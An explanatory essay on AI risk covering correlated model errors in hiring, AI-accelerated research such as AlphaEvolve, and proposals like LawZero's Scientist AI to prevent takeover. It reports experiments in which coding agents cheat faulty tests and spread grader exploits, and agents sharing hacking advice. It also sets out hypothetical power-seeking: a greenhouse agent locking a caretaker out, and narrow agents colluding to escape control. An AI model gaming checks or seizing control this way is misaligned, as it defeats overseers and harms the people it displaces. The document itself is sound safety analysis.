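Some of this agreement may only reflect hard questions, which independent models would also tend to miss together. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the excess agreement shrank a lot and sometimes reversed. They concluded that some excess remained in one of the two question sets. They could not tell whether any remained in the other, because when all the models are alike, any question the models all miss looks hard.

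Why the models fail together makes no difference to an applicant. If her CV is hard to judge and ten models misjudge it, ten employers turn her down. But the reason affects the remedy, because using a different supplier helps only if its model tends to misjudge different CVs.

Newer results suggest that the best models do share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five weaker open models. On these questions, adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlations among the leading models, but difficulty was measured using the weaker models, which are only a rough guide to what strong models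 find hard.

The same paper uses a standard formula for how much independent information *n* judges provide when their errors have an average correlation *ρ*:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

At a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and ten would be worth only 1.7.

As in the career-break example, pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations predicted. People's errors seem to vary more. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three chatbots had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Replacing ten recruiters with ten different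 chatbots could therefore remove much of the variety that protects applicants now.

### An outage that needed no AI

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

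The cause was an ordinary programming error. The software tried to read a 21st value where there were only 20. It didn't need to be intelligent, general or able to pursue goals to cause this damage, and the same error in a product with ten customers would have been a nuisance. The harm was so widespread because the update went to so many machines. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

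### How generality leads to shared dependence

A program that only screens CVs can fail only job applicants. A general-purpose model can screen CVs, assess loan applications and summarise medical notes, and adapting one model is usually cheaper than building three. If it misreads an unusual style of writing, the same person may have trouble with an employer, a bank and a clinic. None of these failures requires generality, but generality makes one product useful in many sectors, so more organisations come to depend on it.

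Systems built on the same general model don't always fail together. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) adapted shared vision and language models to several tasks and got mixed results. The systems failed the same people more often when the researchers trained only a small final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. Many firms now write instructions for a model without changing it, so their systems presumably share even more of its mistakes.

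### Cheating that spreads between agents

The failures described so far had a common cause. Ten employers using the same hiring model would make the same mistakes even if they had no contact with each other. Failures can also spread from one system to another, but only if the systems interact.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

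Catching the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated too. A teammate's cheat may suggest that cheating is allowed, but it also shows other agents how to pass. Labeling it "rejected" removes the suggestion but still leaves the example for them to copy.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was only 12% after three rounds.

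The experiments also include an example of a common cause. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that instruction, 4 of 68 did. These agents had no teammates' work to copy, so the shared instruction must have caused the difference.

The results may not carry over to other work, because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But something similar has happened without a planted cheat. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents had solved 37 of 71 maths problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34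 marked as solved.

Outside an experiment, it is often hard to tell contagion from a common cause. OpenAI's agents shared hacking advice on a message board in July 2026, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Separating the agents would have prevented much of the misbehavior if they mostly influenced each other. If they mostly shared a tendency from training, they would still have misbehaved, though they would have had to find their own methods.

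### Taking the properties away

For the removal test, the harm is the number of good applicants, out of 1,000, whom all ten employers reject. If all ten use the same model, that number is 100.

Removing agency leaves the count at 100, because the model only scores applications. Removing generality also leaves it at 100, because a program that can only score CVs makes the same mistakes ten times. Agency matters more for contagion, where the agents were trying to pass a test and could read each other's work.

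Lowering the shared model's capability makes the harm worse if employers keep using it. If it wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants instead of 10%, the number shut out by every employer rises to 200. Ten separate programs that were equally bad but erred independently would make 2,000 wrong rejections in total, yet practically nobody would be rejected by all ten. So if employers abandoned a poor shared model and returned to their own recruiters, fewer good applicants could be shut out everywhere even as mistakes became more common.

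Reducing deployment breadth has the clearest effect. Suppose five of the employers switch to a second, equally accurate model. If the two models err independently, the count falls from 100 to 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found among leading models, the count falls only to about 60.

### What a second supplier is worth

The second model may also be less accurate. If it wrongly rejects 15% of good applicants, total wrong rejections rise from 1,000 to 1,250. The number of good applicants rejected everywhere falls from 100 to 15 if the models are independent, or to about 75 if their correlation is 0.56. Accepting 250 extra wrong rejections seems reasonable if this spares 85 people from being rejected everywhere, but it is much harder to justify if this spares only 25.

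Kim and colleagues simulated this choice with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews. When 20 firms used various models, about 20% still got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent. In a second simulation, each firm filled one job. Firms made the best hires when they used recent, accurate models, even though these models agreed with each other more than randomly selected ones did.

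Diversity among models can be more useful than studies of voting make it look, because a vote produces one decision, while an applicant with ten employers gets ten. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On the questions they got wrong, the models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the more relevant figure for an applicant who needs only one yes.

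Unsuitable applicants get the same extra chances. If each employer wrongly accepts 10% of them, 65% will get an offer from at least one of ten independent employers, but only 10% will if the employers share a model. The higher rate is tolerable for most jobs, but it would be dangerous for companies that check who is buying hazardous materials, because a poisoner needs only one careless seller. Using different systems protects people when the harm requires every system to fail, but it can make things worse when one failure is enough.

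Pooling could in principle give employers the benefits of both. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms hired better people when they averaged all their independent assessments into one shared score than when each used its own. But every firm would still have to do its own assessment and give it to its competitors, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

A cheaper option is to add some randomness, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours. If each of the ten employers had a person read a random 5% of the applications its software rejected, about 40% of the people whom all ten programs had turned down would have at least one application read. For the average pymetrics position, which had about 2,400 applicants, a person would read roughly 50 more applications.

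## AlphaEvolve and AI research agents: what it takes to speed up AI research

Many of the harms in the earlier cases grow with capability, so how soon they become serious depends on how fast developers improve their models. AI systems now do part of that work. If they speed up AI research, they amplify other risks rather than add a separate harm, because every danger that needs a more capable model arrives sooner and people have less time to prepare for it.

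Suppose that a dangerous ability is four years away at the current pace and the defences against it take three years to build (both figures are invented). If research doubles in speed, the ability arrives after two years, a year before the defences. AI may speed up the defences too, but probably not all of them, because some require new laws, and better software doesn't make parliaments legislate faster. Faster research also has a benefit, since accidents that become rarer as capability increases would become rarer sooner.

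### Drexler's argument

People who fear runaway progress have usually imagined one machine that improves itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that machines better than people at designing machines would cause an "intelligence explosion", and later writers pictured a general agent rewriting its own code. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that such an explosion could happen but argues that it doesn't need a general agent.

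He argues that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better model designs and laying out chips. None requires competence at everything, so a specialised system could do each one. If people can automate any given task, they can eventually automate all of them. Each advance then speeds up the next round of development without any system modifying itself. One stable program helps to build another, and people can test the results in between.

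Drexler also thinks developers would have little reason to build a self-improving general agent. Before they could build one, they would have systems that were good at AI development, and applying those systems to particular tasks, where each part is easy to test and replace, would be more useful. If he is right, rapid AI progress could continue under a ban on general agents.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

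AlphaEvolve is a useful test of this argument because it works on one research problem at a time and has helped improve AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the system as a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. A user states the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and provides an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps.

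1. It picks some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Language models write altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each version and gives it a score.
4. A database stores the results, and the best versions go into later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection. Most changes can make the program worse without doing any damage, because the evaluator rejects them. Suppose one version in 1,000 makes the program 1% faster. Then 100,000 versions produce 100 improvements, and if they all build on each other, the program runs 2.7 times as fast. Real searches eventually run out of improvements, but they can try far more versions than a person would.

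The task is narrow, but AlphaEvolve writes its programs with two versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. A fast version tries many ideas and a stronger one makes better suggestions. Using a general model seems to help. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that specialised in multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), improved on known methods for four-by-four matrices only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve found a method that works for complex numbers and needs 48 multiplications, fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve is also newer, so generality may not explain the whole difference.

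Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent, and it can run unattended for days, but the language models inside it only answer prompts. The evaluator defines the goal, and scaffolding keeps the search going, much as the mailing program kept the spam generator going.

### Small gains for Google, large savings for its engineers

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to VentureBeat, the rule addresses "stranded" resources, such as spare processor time on a machine that has run out of memory. Google DeepMind says the rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

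AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and Google added the change to an upcoming chip after checking that the circuit still gave correct results. In model training, it made one frequent operation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

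The savings in engineers' time are much larger. Google DeepMind says that optimising such operations used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. A year later, its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's chips. The paper also reported that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months.

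The company chose to publish these successes, and its accounts may leave out much of the work of setting up a search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Still, on a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

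AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models it runs on, which is recursive improvement without a self-modifying agent, as Drexler predicted. He also expected people to shift from writing programs to describing tasks and judging results, which describes AlphaEvolve's users well. But it saved only about 1% of training time and computing resources, and it works only on problems where a program can score the answer. It also gives no reason to think that narrow models would be enough. Drexler's argument allows for broad models, since he thinks a system can draw on very broad knowledge while doing a bounded task such as translation.

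### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

By 2026 developers were also giving research work to general agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is probably more reliable than the exact level, if the models rated both months by the same standard.

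This figure measures who leads the work, which is a stricter standard than who writes the code. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, so people must still be leading many projects in which Claude writes nearly all the code. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If people led 100 projects as before, and Claude led 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share would be 26% even though it had taken over none of the old work.

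For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

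Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some acceleration is still likely, because METR's staff saw that evidence and stand by the conclusion. According to Globaia, METR's staff found that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

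### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how much automation can speed up a whole process:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Here *f* is the share of the original work that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster that share gets done. The remaining work, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The table gives the overall speed-up for several values of *f* and *s*.

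| Share of work automated (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

Making the automated part faster soon stops helping much. When 30% of the work is automated, going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast makes almost no difference to the overall speed-up. Raising the automated share from 30% to 95%, with *s* at 100, increases the speed-up from about 1.4 to about 17. The same limit applied to the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, who gained most from removing the last few human steps.

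A narrow tool raises *s* for the tasks it covers. If AlphaEvolve did 5% of a laboratory's work 30 times as fast, the laboratory would be only about 5% faster overall. But ten such tools, each covering a different 5%, would make it about 1.9 times as fast, and nineteen would make it about 12 times as fast. This is Drexler's path to rapid progress, and it is consistent with the formula.

But somebody has to build each tool, write its evaluator and carry results from one tool to the next, and this work counts towards 1 − *f*. For some tasks, such as deciding which question is worth a month of experiments, nobody knows how to write an evaluator. A general agent can raise *f* with much less of this work, because it can move from reading a paper to writing code to interpreting a graph. Autonomy raises *f* further, since a person who has to approve every step is still a bottleneck.

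General systems are also getting better at some of the judgements that narrow tools leave to people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This improvement suggests that people may soon delegate more of these decisions, although Claude and the researcher could agree and both be wrong.

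If the 26% that Claude led were all of *f*, Anthropic's research could go at most 1.35 times as fast, well below METR's central estimate. But Claude also helps with work that people lead. If Claude's 26% took almost no time and people did the other 74% three times as fast as before, the work as a whole would go about four times as fast. So the share of research that AI leads is a poor guide to the total speed-up as long as most of the gain comes from assistance.

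### When experiments and computing power are the limit

The formula so far covers only labour. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and testing an idea about AI training can occupy thousands of chips for days, however fast the researchers work. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even instantaneous labour would only double the project's speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a more flexible model, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

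**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45**

In this model, doubling the speed of software progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research computing also doubles, twice as much labour is enough. The speed has no fixed ceiling, because extra labour can partly make up for missing chips, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. With computing held fixed, 100 times as much labour would make software progress about 13 times as fast, whereas the project that spends half its time waiting could never become more than twice as fast.

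Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power for experiments once AI made them more productive. Allowing for that extra computing power, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input.

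Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without the AI it would not have had that reason to buy them. As in the spam example, when two factors multiply each other, the result can't be divided into fixed shares for each.

Researchers also disagree about how much faster labour must become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute also contributes to progress and grows at its own rate, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, and the compute for experiments stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra thinks the figure is now closer to ten, because researchers find the easiest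 ideas first. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five, and disputes a claim by Anthropic that implies about 40.

The limit on computing power would give people a good deal of protection against sudden acceleration at 40, but much less at five. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff already informally report gains of about twelve times. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong, since people tend to notice the tasks that went quickly. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the best evidence so far against a hard limit, although it covers only one year at one company.

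If computing power is the scarcer input, it is also a good thing to restrict. Tadepalli favours rules that limit how much computing power companies use for research. Such a limit would slow both narrow tools and general agents, since both need chips to test their proposals. Better software would weaken the limit somewhat by getting more out of each chip, but gains the size of AlphaEvolve's 0.7% would hardly matter.

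### Taking the properties away

For the removal test, the harm is the lost time to prepare. A reasonable measure is how long developers using AI would take to make the software advances that would have taken them ten years without it.

Forbidding general agents would lower *f*. Suppose general agents could do 95% of the labour and narrow tools only 30%, both at 100 times the old speed. Labour would go 17 times as fast with the agents and 1.4 times as fast with the tools. By Tadepalli's equation, with research computing fixed, the ten years of advances would take about two years with general agents and a little over eight with narrow tools. In this example, the ban would give people about six more years, but the advances would still come sooner than without AI.

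A ban on general models would slow progress more than a ban on general agents alone, because AlphaEvolve and similar tools use a general model to write their programs. If only general agents were banned, developers could still put general models inside loops like AlphaEvolve, and could build more of these loops as the models improve. AlphaTensor's results suggest that specialised replacements for general models would do some of the same work less well.

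Removing goal-directedness from the model would have little effect, since AlphaEvolve's language models already get their goal from an evaluator. A non-agentic system for doing science could speed up AI research in the same way if somebody put it in a loop with an evaluator. Lowering the model's capability would reduce both *s* and *f*, because a weaker model would be slower to find improvements and would fail at more of the tasks.

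Limiting autonomy would probably slow developers less now than later, because most of the current gain comes from helping researchers. It would also keep a person involved between one model and the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this hasn't happened yet. The Decoder quotes the company's warning that rare misalignment could compound under those conditions, "growing more frequent but less understood". A person who inspects each new model might notice a fault before it carries over to the next, though this becomes less likely if models arrive faster than anyone can inspect them.

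A ban on general agents would also become harder to maintain. Drexler concedes that the services he describes would make such agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build them unless others actively prevent it. With better narrow tools, a smaller group could build one with less money, so a ban that now only has to cover a few large companies might later have to cover many more developers.

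## Proposals to prevent AI takeover by removing one property

Faster AI research is most worrying if it leads to takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. This has never happened, so the evidence is mostly argument. Several researchers argue that a takeover would require AI that combines high capability, generality and agency. If they are right, people could build AI with any of these properties without risking takeover, provided nobody combined all three.

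### What a takeover would require

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a detailed version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument concerns systems with three properties.

1. Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
2. Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
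3. Strategic awareness: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A Go program plans very well, but it models only the board, so it can't represent the engineer who might switch it off. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins beats people at a valuable scientific task but makes no plans. An auction bot pursues an outcome on its own but is no better than people at anything that brings much power. Carlsmith's list doesn't include generality, but strategic awareness requires some of it, because representing the value of power takes a fair amount of knowledge about computers, money, laws and people.

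These properties don't explain why a system would attempt a takeover, and in later work Carlsmith adds conditions on motivation and opportunity. The system has to care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be worth acquiring. Seizing power must also look better to it than its best alternative. That depends on its chance of success, how much it would gain by winning, how well it would do otherwise, and whether it is averse to the lying or violence involved.

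Almost any goal could give an AI system a motive to take over, because power keeps options open. Suppose that a system's future could turn out in ten ways, and that only one of them remains possible if somebody switches it off. If its preferred outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, it has a reason to stay on in nine cases out of ten. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore expect capable agents, even those with harmless assignments, to develop subgoals of preserving themselves and gaining more control over their surroundings. This is only a tendency, because developers don't pick goals at random and some goals, such as finishing a sum in the next ten seconds, give a system no use for money or allies.

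### Two lists of three properties

Anthony Aguirre sees the danger in AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he counts an auction bot, a small language model and AlphaGo among the least problematic systems. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them will take major effort. He would rule out systems with all three.

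Bengio's list consists of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. The two lists divide up much the same ground differently.

| Property | Aguirre's list | Bengio's list |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Generality | Generality | Part of intelligence |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Not separate |
| Goal-directedness | Not separate | Goal-directedness |
| Affordances | Not separate | Affordances |

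Only Aguirre treats generality as a separate property. Bengio treats narrowing a system as one way to reduce its intelligence, so on his view a program with superhuman knowledge of a single subject still counts as having limited intelligence.

The lists also lead to different views of a highly intelligent, general system that only answers questions. Aguirre would allow it but manage it carefully, because it has two of his three properties. Bengio and colleagues consider strictly non-agentic AI the safest kind and propose to build it.

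In 2025 they claimed that an AI system needs all three of their properties to pose the danger, so eliminating any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker claim that removing one "substantially reduces" the risk. Fornasiere, Richardson and their colleagues work at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. The weaker claim is easier to defend because each property is a matter of degree, and a developer may remove less of it than intended. LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, therefore restricts both goal-directedness and affordances.

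### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each a probability based on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions. Its answers are always probabilities, which it gets by averaging over the theories:

**P(event) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(event, if the theory is true)**

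Suppose somebody asks whether releasing a new fish into a lake would wipe out a native species. The risk is 1% under one theory, which has a 70% probability of being right, and 40% under another, which has a 30% probability. Weighted by these probabilities, the average risk is 12.7%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would answer 1%, which could lead somebody to release the fish.

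LawZero wants to keep goals out of the predictor in two ways. The first is to attribute claims in the training text to their sources before training. As with sycophancy, a model that imitates human writing may pick up people's habits and aims along with the facts. Under LawZero's plan, the sentence "the Sun revolves around the Earth" would become a record that Ptolemy wrote it, and the system would learn to explain why he did so instead of learning to write the same thing.

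The second is consequence invariance, LawZero's term for never rewarding the predictor in training for what happens after somebody uses its answers. For example, a predictor might publish the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a predictor free to choose between them would be choosing how likely the bank is to fail. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true could teach the predictor to make the world more predictable.

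LawZero's solution is to ask conditional questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the published figure is 5%. Ordinary code then selects the figure to publish, using rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

### The chance that training goes wrong

A predictor might acquire goals during training even if nobody rewards it for having them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to put a limit on the chance of this. They first define a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with a safety filter, raises the odds of that harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. They then prove that

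**P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R**

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000 (both figures are invented), the chance of a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in a million.

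The proof is a few lines long, and its usefulness depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and his co-authors expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that all serve the same end. One of their examples is a safety filter for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

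That figure is only an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a single network's mistakes often share a cause. If one blind spot led to all 10,000 misses, the chance could be close to 1%, just as one shared hiring model can reject the same applicant ten times. Experiments could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

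The theorem also covers only goals that arise inside a single predictor. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, several predictors interacting, or agents that somebody builds on top of a predictor.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

The last of these exclusions is the most serious, because such an agent is easy to build. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have scaffolding carry out the answer, and feed the results back in.

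Suppose a volunteer wants to keep a community greenhouse warm and writes a short program to do it.

1. The program stores the goal, which is to keep the greenhouse above 15°C, and the latest temperature readings.
2. It lists the actions it could take.
3. For each action, it asks the predictor how likely the goal is to succeed if the program takes that action.
4. It takes the action with the highest probability.
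5. It records what happened and goes back to step 2.

On the first day the predictor gives 20% for doing nothing, 50% for closing the vents and 90% for turning on the heater, so the program turns on the heater. The predictor doesn't prefer warm tomatoes to frozen ones, and would have answered questions about freezing them in the same way. But together the predictor and the program form a goal-directed system with a memory, some affordances and as much autonomy as the volunteer allows.

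The heater's remaining 10% chance of failure comes from the caretaker, who switches it off one day in ten to save money. If the program can also change his password, it can lock him out of the controls and raise the chance of success to 100%. In step 4 it does so, gaining a little power over a person to help the tomatoes. This happens even though every answer from the predictor was honest and nobody gave the system a harmful goal.

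The advantage of locking the caretaker out grows with the length of the plan. If he keeps his access, the chance that he never switches off the heater is 90% over one day but only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, over 30 days. Locking him out gives 100% in both cases. Suppose the volunteer had subtracted 20 percentage points from the score of any action that changes someone's access. Locking him out would then score 80%, which is lower than 90% over one day but much higher than 4% over 30 days. This is a good reason to restrict agents to short plans, as the 2025 paper suggests.

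The list in step 2 matters too. If it contains only the heater and the vents, the program can't lock anybody out. But newer versions of Scientist AI include a generator that proposes ideas, and Fornasiere and colleagues don't require it to be as neutral as the predictor. A volunteer who used it to write the list would get more inventive suggestions, but some might be harmful.

The designers' main safeguard is to have the predictor check actions before anyone carries them out. The program could use another copy of Scientist AI to estimate how likely each action is to deprive people of control over their own equipment, and reject any action with an estimate above 1%. That should prevent the lockout. However, the volunteer wrote the rest of the program and can delete this check just as easily.

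LawZero would also restrict members of the public to asking the system factual questions, and bar them from asking what an expert or other agent would do. The greenhouse program might well comply with both rules, since its questions are only about what would happen to the temperature after each action. A filter for harmful questions might catch the one about the password, but would probably allow the rest.

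### Narrow agents that work together

Developers could let agents keep their goals but limit each one's knowledge to a single field. Bengio and colleagues think a narrow agent is unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, even if it is superhuman in its own field. The choice of field matters a lot, and they would avoid building agents for persuasion or hacking.

Their main worry is collusion. Suppose that escaping requires finding a flaw in some software, paying for servers, persuading an employee to open a file and hiding the resulting traffic. If four agents each had a different one of these skills, tests would show that none could escape alone, but together they could. Testing every pair wouldn't reveal the problem either, and would soon become impractical, because 1,000 agents make 499,500 pairs.

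Agents can coordinate without anyone planning it. Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the agents in the 2026 incidents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. But those agents were general, and collusion should be harder for narrow ones. To collude, agents would need a way to communicate, something each could gain, and some idea of what the others could do. A driving program that knows only about roads has no way to work out that a trading program could pay for its servers.

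A general system, a person or scaffolding could coordinate the narrow systems. Aguirre recommends building composite systems under strict human control, in which each part is limited and only the whole is both general and highly capable. Without the human control, the same design produces a general agent made of narrow parts. A safety rule applied to each part separately would miss that agent.

An agent that only designs AI models is narrow by most definitions, but it might design a model that is broader. Restricting agents to one field therefore provides little protection if that field is AI research.

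### Keeping systems weak

An AI system that is too weak to win a conflict with people can't take over, whatever its goals. It also has a reason to cooperate, since it would do better by working with people than by fighting them and losing. Bengio and colleagues warn that this reason disappears once the system is strong enough to win. A weak agent's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger agent with the same goals would behave.

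A limit on capability has to apply to many copies working together as well as to each copy. A thousand copies of a moderately skilled agent can divide up a task and share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. If the limit covers only a single copy, somebody could get around it by renting more computers to run more copies.

Every developer also has to keep to the limit. Suppose 50 developers could build a system above it, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, through carelessness or ambition. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Halving each developer's chance reduces this only to about 39%. If better methods later allow 500 developers to build such a system, even a 1% chance for each makes a breach almost certain.

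The same arithmetic applies to any rule that every developer must follow, including a ban on giving AI systems goals. But a limit on capability is probably harder to maintain than most such rules, because it requires companies to give up the quality that customers pay for.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems without agency will lose out to agents. His first reason is economic. If a shop uses a tool to suggest prices for 10,000 products and an employee takes ten seconds to confirm each, a full update takes about 28 hours. A rival that lets an agent set its prices can finish in minutes, and may earn more even though the agent makes some mistakes.

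Gwern's second reason is that agents should be better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on, while a passive system has to work with what it is given.

LawZero has a fairly good reply to this second argument, because a system can choose experiments by how much information they would provide, without preferring any particular result. Suppose two theories are equally likely. In one experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is. In another, the chances are 60% and 40%. The first experiment provides about 0.53 bits of information on average and the second about 0.03, so the first is about 18 times as informative, whichever theory is true. People can then decide whether to run it.

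This doesn't remove every incentive to interfere with the world, since a system could also gain information by tampering with the source of that information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such tampering from the experiments the system may propose. That seems feasible for observations with a telescope, but would be harder for an experiment on a company or an election, where almost any way of getting information affects people.

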